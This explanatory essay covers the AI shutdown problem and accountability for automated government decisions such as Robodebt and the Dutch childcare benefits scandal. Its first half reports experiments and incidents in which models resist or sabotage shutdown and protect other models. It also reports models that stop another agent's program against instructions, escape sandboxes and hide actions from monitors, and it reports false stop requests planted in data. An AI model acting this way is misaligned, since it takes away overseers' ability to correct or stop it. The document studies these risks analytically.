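In a radio talk in 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason why this might be difficult. A machine can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running, so having a goal is enough to give it a reason to avoid a shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a shorter version from co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

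Institutions often outlive their goals. President Roosevelt founded the American charity now called March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. A vaccine became available in 1955, and three years later the charity turned to birth defects instead of closing. A machine whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have no reason to look for new work once the coffee was delivered. It would also have no reason to resist being shut down if it predicted that a better machine would fetch the coffee instead.

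In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an AI may have many goals, including respect for what people want. A catastrophe would also frustrate most goals that involve human beings. Anyone who claims that an AI would resist a shutdown meant to prevent a catastrophe must therefore show that it cares little about people or cares more about its other goals. The objection is weakest for a system trained mainly to finish tasks, because finishing them may matter more to it than anything else.

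### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In their model, a robot is considering an action worth *u* to the human it serves. The robot cares only about her interests, but it doesn't know whether *u* is positive or negative. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, which is worth E[*u*], the average of the possible values of *u* weighted by their probabilities.
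- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her its plan and wait. If she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when *u* is positive and switches the robot off when *u* is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(*u*, 0)].

With such a human, waiting is never worse than the other two choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly, because the robot learns from her decision.

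Suppose the benefits office's agent finds what looks like an error in thousands of records and could correct them all. A right correction is worth +10 and a wrong one −20, and the agent estimates a 0.8 probability that this one is right. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the agent waits for a supervisor who never makes mistakes, she will allow the correction if it is right and block it if it is wrong, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

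If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, she blocks some good corrections and allows some bad ones. Waiting for her decision is then worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*, which is more than the 4 from acting without her only if *e* is below one third. If she errs half the time, waiting is worth only 2, so the agent would serve her better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

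The agent's confidence matters as much as the supervisor's judgement. If the agent becomes 99 per cent sure that the correction is right, acting is worth 9.7, and waiting is better only if the supervisor errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. An AI that keeps learning what people want may therefore have less and less reason to defer to them, a problem known on Arbital as fully updated deference. This does no harm if the AI is right, but people want an off switch mainly for when it is confident and wrong.

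Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to defer than a fixed error rate does. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. Even a perfectly rational supervisor can decide wrongly if she lacks a fact that the agent has, as is likely when the agent has read thousands of files and she has read only a summary.

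A senior official who is sure of her programme and thinks ministers usually misjudge it is in much the same position as the confident robot. Such officials sometimes delay orders they think foolish. But the official also has a career to protect, whereas the robot has no interests of its own, so the game leaves out the principal-agent problem. It shows that even a loyal AI can have a reason to disable its switch, but it doesn't show how to build a loyal AI.

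### The problem of corrigibility

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to build a corrigible AI. Such an AI would tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or switch it off, and would not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It would also tend to repair broken safety measures and keep itself correctable as it changed.

Rewarding an AI for accepting a shutdown doesn't work well. Suppose an agent scores 100 points for finishing its task. If a shutdown is worth 90 points, the agent does better by preventing it, and if it is worth 110, the agent does better by causing one instead of doing the task. At exactly 100, the agent is indifferent, so it has no reason to protect the off switch either. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares and his co-authors achieved indifference at best.

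In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved theorems that generalize the difficulty. One of them, as Thorstad presents it, concerns an agent that has consistent preferences, plans by reasoning backwards from outcomes, and cares about tampering with its shutdown button only for the results. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, and if it prefers what would follow a press, it will reliably get the button pressed. A competent agent will usually prefer one of the two.

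Thorstad replies that his dog would rather eat something disgusting he has found in the street, but drops it when told to. In Thorstad's view, the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes may also care about the request itself. Such an agent would not be indifferent to tampering, so the theorem would not apply to it. Thornley doubts that developers could reliably train an aversion to tampering, so the disagreement is largely about training, which a theorem about preferences can't settle.

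Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any set of goals that would have produced the right behaviour in training. They conclude that in some new situations most of those goals would favour staying on, because there are many ways to continue and only one way to stop. Thorstad thinks the assumption is implausible for current models, which apply general lessons to unfamiliar cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one.

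Thornley proposes building agents that have no preference between shutting down sooner and shutting down later. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button delayed the end of the game. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long games and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

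Thorstad objects that an agent that picks short and long games equally often does worse. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, this agent collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent that presses the button collects 100. Whether that loss is acceptable depends partly on how often real models resist a shutdown.

### What models do when told they will be shut down

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger its own shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to reach later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

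These models had a task to finish, and nobody had told them to put the shutdown first. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered its rate to 2 per cent.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes the study's surprising finding that most models were more likely to resist shutdown if the instruction was in the system prompt, where a deployer puts its standing orders.

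Researchers at Google DeepMind thought that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance. When they told three models that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and explained exactly what to do when it was due, the resistance disappeared. It did not return even when the models were told that a better system would replace them. The models also complied every time if the shutdown came after they had finished the problems, as Omohundro's argument would predict for a machine whose only goal was the task.

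A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, repeated both experiments on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs when given Palisade's original instruction to allow a shutdown, compared with 23 per cent in Palisade's larger sample. It never resisted when given DeepMind's clearer wording.

The DeepMind result is good evidence against an innate drive to survive, which Palisade had not claimed to find. It is weaker evidence against the instrumental argument, since avoiding a shutdown in order to finish a task is what we would expect if that argument were right. The result is reassuring because one clear sentence could override the model's reasoning. But an operator has to think of the sentence beforehand, and a sentence that works for one model may not work for another.

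In 2026, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* described an experiment in which a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room with a large shutdown button. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in simulation.

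In October 2026 the Chinese safety organisation Fangcun AI tested a recent version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*. The model disabled the shutdown in 39 per cent of trials when it received only a warning, and in 2.56 per cent when researchers clearly told it to allow the shutdown. In a separate test, it stopped another AI agent's program to free memory for its own task, despite an explicit instruction to leave that program alone. Fangcun AI still judged this version safer in many respects than DeepSeek's earlier models.

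Some models also protect other models. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which researchers gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven took steps to preserve the other model without being asked. In a test by researchers from Stuttgart and Oxford, agents tried to prevent a partner's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases, according to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site. They did so more often when more agents took part and when the shutdown seemed more final. Officials also cover for colleagues, but usually for ones they know. If models protect each other, using one to supervise or switch off another becomes less reliable.

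### Requests that an agent can check

In most of these experiments, the model received only an announcement and had no way to check who had sent it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Thornley, inserted a request to stop into recordings of unfinished software tasks and let the agent verify the sender's digital signature before deciding whether to stop. It tested seven models on 150 tasks, with six wordings of the request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

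The agents did not stop at the first request in 0.8 per cent of tests on a set of programming problems, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers at work. At 3.6 per cent, a company that told 1,000 agents to stop would expect about 36 not to stop the first time.

The researchers had also run the tests with no way to check who sent the request. In another experiment, they hid false stop requests in the files and data that agents read while working. The correct response was to ignore these requests and continue. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

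| Model | Failed to comply with a request it could check | Failed to comply with a request it could not check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
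| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that can't verify who is giving an order may obey an impostor as readily as its owner. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored few genuine shutdown requests but also obeyed most of the false ones, which would let a saboteur halt a company's work. Fable 5 ignored almost all the false requests, but also nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. Most models did much better once they could verify the request. Armies have the same problem with orders given by radio, and solve it with codes that prove who is speaking.

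In the recordings of real developers, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents' stated reason was to finish their work first. Kimi K3 received a budget warning that included an instruction to stop, and treated it as a reason to hurry.

Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the highest failure rate, is the open-weight model that Willison ran on his laptop. These failures were still mild compared with sabotage. The agents carried on or asked for a delay, and the researchers blocked any further work. The researchers did not test whether an agent would try to stop the request from being sent, or how agents behave outside software work.

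In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a more ambiguous case from inside the company. A model working as a researcher's assistant had read in internal messages that an update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but instead saved handover notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not count this as misalignment, but he thought a model that prepares for shutdowns could make other incidents worse. According to Inc. Russia, nobody outside OpenAI has checked the account.

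A conscientious employee would do much the same before going on leave. But an employee who plans to return after being dismissed still needs someone to let her in. Similarly, *The Law of Stop* argues that a model can only produce text, so its resistance takes effect only when another program carries out what the text requests. Whoever controls that program's permissions can therefore prevent a model from restarting itself, whatever it writes. In this case, the researcher granted the necessary permissions.

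### Users who want a model back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users found the new model colder, and some had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend or partner. Users protested, and within about a day Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, which the company soon did.

OpenAI tried again the following year, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal, which their earlier protests had delayed by about six months.

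GPT-4o took no part in this dispute, but users defended it partly because of its warmth. In April 2025 OpenAI had reversed an update that made the model excessively flattering. That November several families sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their relatives to take their own lives. A model's warmth could therefore make it more harmful to some users and also harder to withdraw, because other users are attached to it.

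In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Oliver Sourbut predicted that pressure against unplugging AI might come as much from emotional attachment and misplaced concern for the welfare of AI systems as from economic dependence. He saw large risks in letting people regard AI systems as pets, friends or partners. Few citizens feel that way about state institutions such as a tax office or the Stasi.

An agency's clients usually have to persuade a legislature, which can take years, whereas ChatGPT's subscribers could cancel immediately. But OpenAI had removed GPT-4o as part of a product launch and could restore it without defying anyone. Users would have less influence over a company under a government order. Claude Fable 5 came back after 19 days because the government lifted its controls, not because customers complained.

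Organisations that depend on a model can delay a shutdown for longer, even if they have no affection for it, because they may have to test a replacement, rewrite software and retrain staff. Even President Trump's order against Claude gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and a hospital might need just as long.

### Owners who gain from carrying on

The owner usually has the easiest access to the off switch and the most to lose by using it. Suppose continuing a training run is worth $500 million to a developer but carries a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the developer $2 billion and everybody else $20 billion. The developer's expected loss is $100 million, so it has a financial reason to continue, even though it ought to stop because the total expected loss is $1.1 billion. Competition makes stopping even less attractive, because rivals can use the time to catch up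 or win over customers.

Other companies have had to decide whether to withdraw a product after people died. In 1982 somebody put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller, and seven people around Chicago died. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson, was not to blame, but it recalled about 31 million bottles at a cost of roughly $100 million. Boeing kept its 737 MAX in service after one crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people. A second crash killed 157 people the following March, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days. Johnson & Johnson could sell Tylenol again in safer packaging, whereas airlines had built their schedules around Boeing's aircraft and had ordered thousands more.

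OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in 2026. In July, it reported suspending limited internal access to an experimental model that had got around its restrictions and posted code publicly, according to Inc. Russia. It restored access after adding more monitoring and training. Alex Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its closed environment.

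In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its shutdown systems and resumed training on 1 October.

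These pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes stop without an order, even in a competitive market. OpenAI lost research time, and few agencies suspend their own work after a mistake. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI kept selling its existing models while it paused training and internal use. The pauses also came after the Hugging Face break-in, when the company faced investigations and a possible shutdown law. Before the break-in, executives had reportedly gone ahead with tests despite employees' warnings about monitoring. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if the dangerous model were its best-selling product and nobody outside knew of the danger.

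OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research published a review of OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a pilot earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

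## Accountability when a machine takes part in the decision

Most people harmed by an AI system's bad decision want someone to explain it, listen to their objection and correct the mistake; they don't need the system switched off. Governments have for years used software to make or prepare decisions about benefits, taxes and schools, most of it far simpler than today's models. Two of the worst cases, in Australia and the Netherlands, show how accountability can fail when a machine takes part in the decision.

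### The parts of accountability

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds all the parts of Mark Bovens's definition of accountability in Magna Carta. In 1215 the king of England had to answer to 25 elected barons. Any four of them could bring him a complaint and demand that he put it right, and if he refused, the barons could use force.

Suppose the benefits office in the earlier example refuses a woman's application for housing support on the recommendation of a model it rents.

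| Part | When an official decides alone | When a rented model recommends the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The official and her department | The official, the department, the developer and any company in between |
| Forum | A tribunal, court, ombudsman or parliament | The same |
| Duty to explain | The official gives her reasons | The department can give the facts, the rule and the model's output |
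| Questioning | The forum asks the official for more | Somebody must know enough about the model to answer |
| Judgement | The forum compares the decision with the law | The same, if the forum can get the records |
| Consequences | A reversal, compensation, discipline | The same for people and organisations, but only correction or withdrawal for the model |

The forum changes least, because a tribunal can hear an appeal whoever prepared the decision. The actor becomes harder to identify, since the official can blame the model, the department can blame the supplier, and the supplier can say it only sold a recommendation. Bovens called this the problem of many hands, and it was common in large organisations long before they had computers.

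Software also changes who makes the important choices. In 2002 Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computer systems that processed cases from start to finish had replaced officials who once met applicants and judged their cases. Much of the officials' discretion passed to the people who designed the systems. A tribunal that questions an official about a decision may therefore be questioning someone who had little influence over it.

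The duty to explain is easier to satisfy than people often assume. The applicant needs to know which facts the office relied on, which rule it applied and what would have changed the result, but not how billions of numbers produced her refusal. The office can find out some of what she needs to know by rerunning her application with a different income. But the model's own explanation, as noted earlier, is no substitute for an official's reasons.

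Questioning fails when nobody can answer. From about 2010 the school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with a company's secret formula, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores. The ratings influenced pay rises and dismissals, but neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software had calculated them. In 2017 a judge ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial, and the district then settled. Kun describes the outcome less exactly, as a court victory for the teachers about a decade after the formula was introduced.

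### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office held income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The system divided the longer figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two differed and the person could not explain why, the system recorded a debt.

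This could create a debt for someone who owed nothing. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, or A$26,000 in total. She then stops work to study and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight.

1. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.
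2. That is A$800 above the limit, so it calculates that her benefit should have been A$400 lower.
3. Over 13 fortnights, it finds an overpayment of A$5,200.
4. A 10 per cent penalty would bring her bill to A$5,720.

She owes nothing. Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to admit in 2019 that such debts were unlawful, had a similar history, having worked full-time for six months before claiming a student benefit. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford analysed government data on people who had earned money in a year when they received benefits. About 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment benefit and fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income throughout the year.

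The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These totals appear in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), in which the Federal Court approved a first settlement. The court declared a debt invalid if officials had relied only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned a steady income.

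The Department of Social Services had legal advice from 2014 that the plan needed new legislation. In early 2015 it repeated the concern to the Department of Human Services, which was designing the scheme. On 20 February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed a document that mentioned a possible need for legislation, according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal. The proposal that later went to the cabinet left out the plan to use averaging.

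By the end of 2016 the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that several inquiries by oversight agencies also failed to end the scheme. It ran for more than four years. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) finds that its unlawfulness was certainly clear by 2017, two and a half years before the government stopped it.

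### Who has answered for Robodebt

In 2021 the court saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and approved a settlement of about A$112 million. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, then uncovered much more evidence of this. The people affected reopened the case and added a claim of misfeasance in public office, the knowing or reckless misuse of official powers. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million.

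About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. After A$35 million goes to the company that financed the lawsuit, that leaves roughly A$3,500 each. Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

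Far less has happened to the people who ran it. The royal commission referred five officials and Morrison, who had since been prime minister, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026 the NACC announced in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled officials at the other department in 2015 about the use of averaging. Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

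Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted on these findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that a criminal court would not have enough evidence, because it could not legally use what they told the commission. Wilson had admitted that she probably left the 2014 legal advice out of a reply to the Ombudsman. The commission obtained a fuller explanation than a criminal court might have, but much of it could not be used to punish anyone.

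The public service commissioner reported in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Those who had left could not be disciplined. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended that the law allow formal findings of misconduct against former officials, including heads of agencies. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), all the investigations that the royal commission requested in a sealed chapter, including one by the police, have ended. No criminal conviction appears to have resulted.

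### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents an advance to cover part of the cost of childcare. In the 2010s its tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or demanded that they repay all of it. Many had made only small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an incomplete record of payments.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model was closer to modern AI than Robodebt was, because it learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials checking applications received no explanation for the high scores. For a time, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory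 and fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its handling of nationality data.

How much a parent had to repay depended on how the tax authority and the country's highest administrative court read the law, not on the model. They read it as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit if they could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs. Suppose a mother had childcare costs of 12,000 euros, received 10,000 in benefits and could not prove that she had paid the last 600. She would have had to repay all 10,000. Under a proportional rule, she would have owed 500 euros, or 5 per cent of the benefit, because she could not account for 5 per cent of the costs.

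Officials believed they had no discretion to reduce such a bill, and for years the court agreed. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the same law allowed proportional repayment.

The tax authority had also ignored warnings from inside and outside. In March 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo saying that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The memo did not become public until 2020, and Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensation in December 2024. The national ombudsman had also called for compensation in August 2017.

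A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Rutte stayed on as caretaker, won the election and formed another government with the same four parties. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority.

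The state promised at least 30,000 euros to each parent it recognised as a victim. By 2025 nearly 70,000 had applied and officials had recognised more than 40,000. Many were still waiting for a decision on compensation above the basic sum for losses that could include a house, a business or a marriage.

### What the machines did and what the institutions did

Robodebt used simple automation, not AI. It divided one number by another and compared the result with a third, which any clerk could have done by hand. The mistake was in a method people could understand, so the scheme is poor evidence that opaque technology prevents accountability.

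The computer mainly added scale. By late 2016 the system was widely reported to be sending about 20,000 letters a week, as many as officials had previously sent in a year. Automation also made it easy to remove a check. Compliance officers had previously examined the file, contacted the recipient and asked employers for information, according to a royal commission text reposted by Self-Employed Australia. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

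People chose the averaging rule, shifted the burden of proof and misled those who asked about it. Clerks applying the same rule by hand would have produced the same false debts, but more slowly. The same computers would have done much less damage if the department had accepted the first tribunal decisions against averaging.

The Dutch model was itself unfair because it made the authority more likely to check foreigners. But parents flagged by a perfectly fair model would have faced the same repayment rule. Officials also selected many victims without using the model, for instance by investigating everyone who used a particular childminding agency. Under a proportional rule, a mother whom the model had unfairly flagged might have owed 500 euros instead of 10,000.

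Both scandals are therefore mainly failures of institutions. They still matter for AI, because an agency that ignores its lawyers and tribunals when its software is simple is unlikely to do better with software that nobody fully understands. An agency using a modern model could also claim more believably that nobody could have known.

### A human in the loop

The usual remedy is to require a person to review what the machine recommends. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, though that requirement does not yet apply.

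Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of a human check can make a faulty system seem acceptable and let the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human review works. The public would have a chance to examine and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

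A reviewer can add more errors than she corrects. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. If its reviewer corrects a fifth of those errors but wrongly overrules 2 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, she removes 10 errors and adds 19, leaving 59 wrong decisions instead of 50.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment on whether people correct biased AI recommendations. Researchers at the European Commission, led by Alexia Gaudeul, asked 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that discriminated. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

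Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found a similar effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job candidates of different races. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, people chose candidates of each race at similar rates. When the simulated AI favoured one race, people favoured that race too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. The participants were not professional recruiters and nobody's job was at stake, so the figure may not apply to real hiring.

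Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from bad AI advice. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone over 80, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which parts of an image had influenced the model did not significantly reduce that drop.

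The evidence from officials is more mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found no general tendency to trust an algorithm more than a human expert. In the second experiment, 904 members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from a machine or a person. The civil servants did not do this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected that the childcare scandal, which had recently been in the news, had made them more careful.

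The most encouraging result comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that staff were more likely to overrule the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. Unlike most participants in the experiments, the staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records.

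A human check seems most useful when the reviewer has information the model lacks, time to consider it and permission to disagree. The Dutch officials who checked high-scoring applications saw a score but no reasons for it, and they thought the law gave them no choice about repayment. An official who must approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

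### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who cannot prevent mistakes can still take the blame for them. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Likewise, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

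Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. When ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused more on these than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

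A later court case fits the pattern. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software failed to predict her path, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

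Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never needs them to intervene, and Uber had designed a system that relied on her doing so alone for hours. The company had also made most of the decisions that led to the death, although she had the last chance to prevent it.

Junior clerks did not end up taking the blame for the welfare scandals, perhaps because the inquiries could obtain their superiors' emails and memos. Without such an inquiry, an applicant who complains will probably deal only with the clerk whose name is on the letter.

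### Who should have to answer

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) argues that responsibility for every decision must end with a human who has both discretion and an aversion to punishment. A person in a moral crumple zone fears punishment but lacks discretion. An AI system may have something like discretion, but its operators can add or delete any aversion to punishment at will, so no legal system can rely on it. When people treat the machine as responsible anyway, they create what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink", which hides the responsibility gap described earlier by making it seem that someone is responsible.

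Their framework also requires that officials be able to verify that a system's output is correct, and that an agency not introduce AI where doing so would damage the agency's faithfulness to the law or its long-term stability. Part of that stability comes from officials having different consciences, and an agency could lose that variety by replacing the officials with one model, even a fair one.

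Schmitz and Bryson do not think officials need to understand a model's internal workings. For example, if a model lists the points on which two documents disagree, an official can check the list by reading both documents. They claim such checks are always feasible when an agency starts from laws people can read and produces results people can understand. This seems too optimistic for predictions. If a model gives a family a 70 per cent risk of fraud, an official can't verify that score by reading the file, because the family either committed fraud or did not. She could compare the scores of thousands of families with later findings, but she still wouldn't know whether to believe the score in front of her.

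Kun centres accountability on the AI system, but a responsible party, such as its developer or operator, answers the forum's questions on its behalf. Kun's sequence begins when somebody delegates a task to the system, follows the parts of Bovens's definition and ends when the developer updates the system. Kun insists on the sanction, without which a powerful company could refuse to answer.

His example of success is pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants. In 2020 outside researchers audited its models, partly to see whether the company correctly applied the American "four-fifths rule". Under this rule, if an employer selects 50 per cent of applicants from the most successful group, a rate below 40 per cent for any other group is a sign of discrimination. The company passed. But it had cooperated voluntarily, the audit included no real debate between the two sides, and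 the only sanction was publication. The company would also have had 30 days to fix any fault before the public heard of it. Rejected applicants who wanted to know why they had failed had no part in the process.

In both accounts, the machine itself cannot answer to a forum, but they differ over whether an organisation is enough. Kun allows the responsible party to be a company, which has money for compensation and the technical knowledge to correct its product. Schmitz and Bryson want a person to be ultimately responsible, and the history of corporate punishment supports their view, since companies can pay fines while the managers responsible keep their jobs. An agency could require both by obliging the supplier, by contract, to explain and repair the model, and by naming a senior official who can suspend it and who answers for its use.

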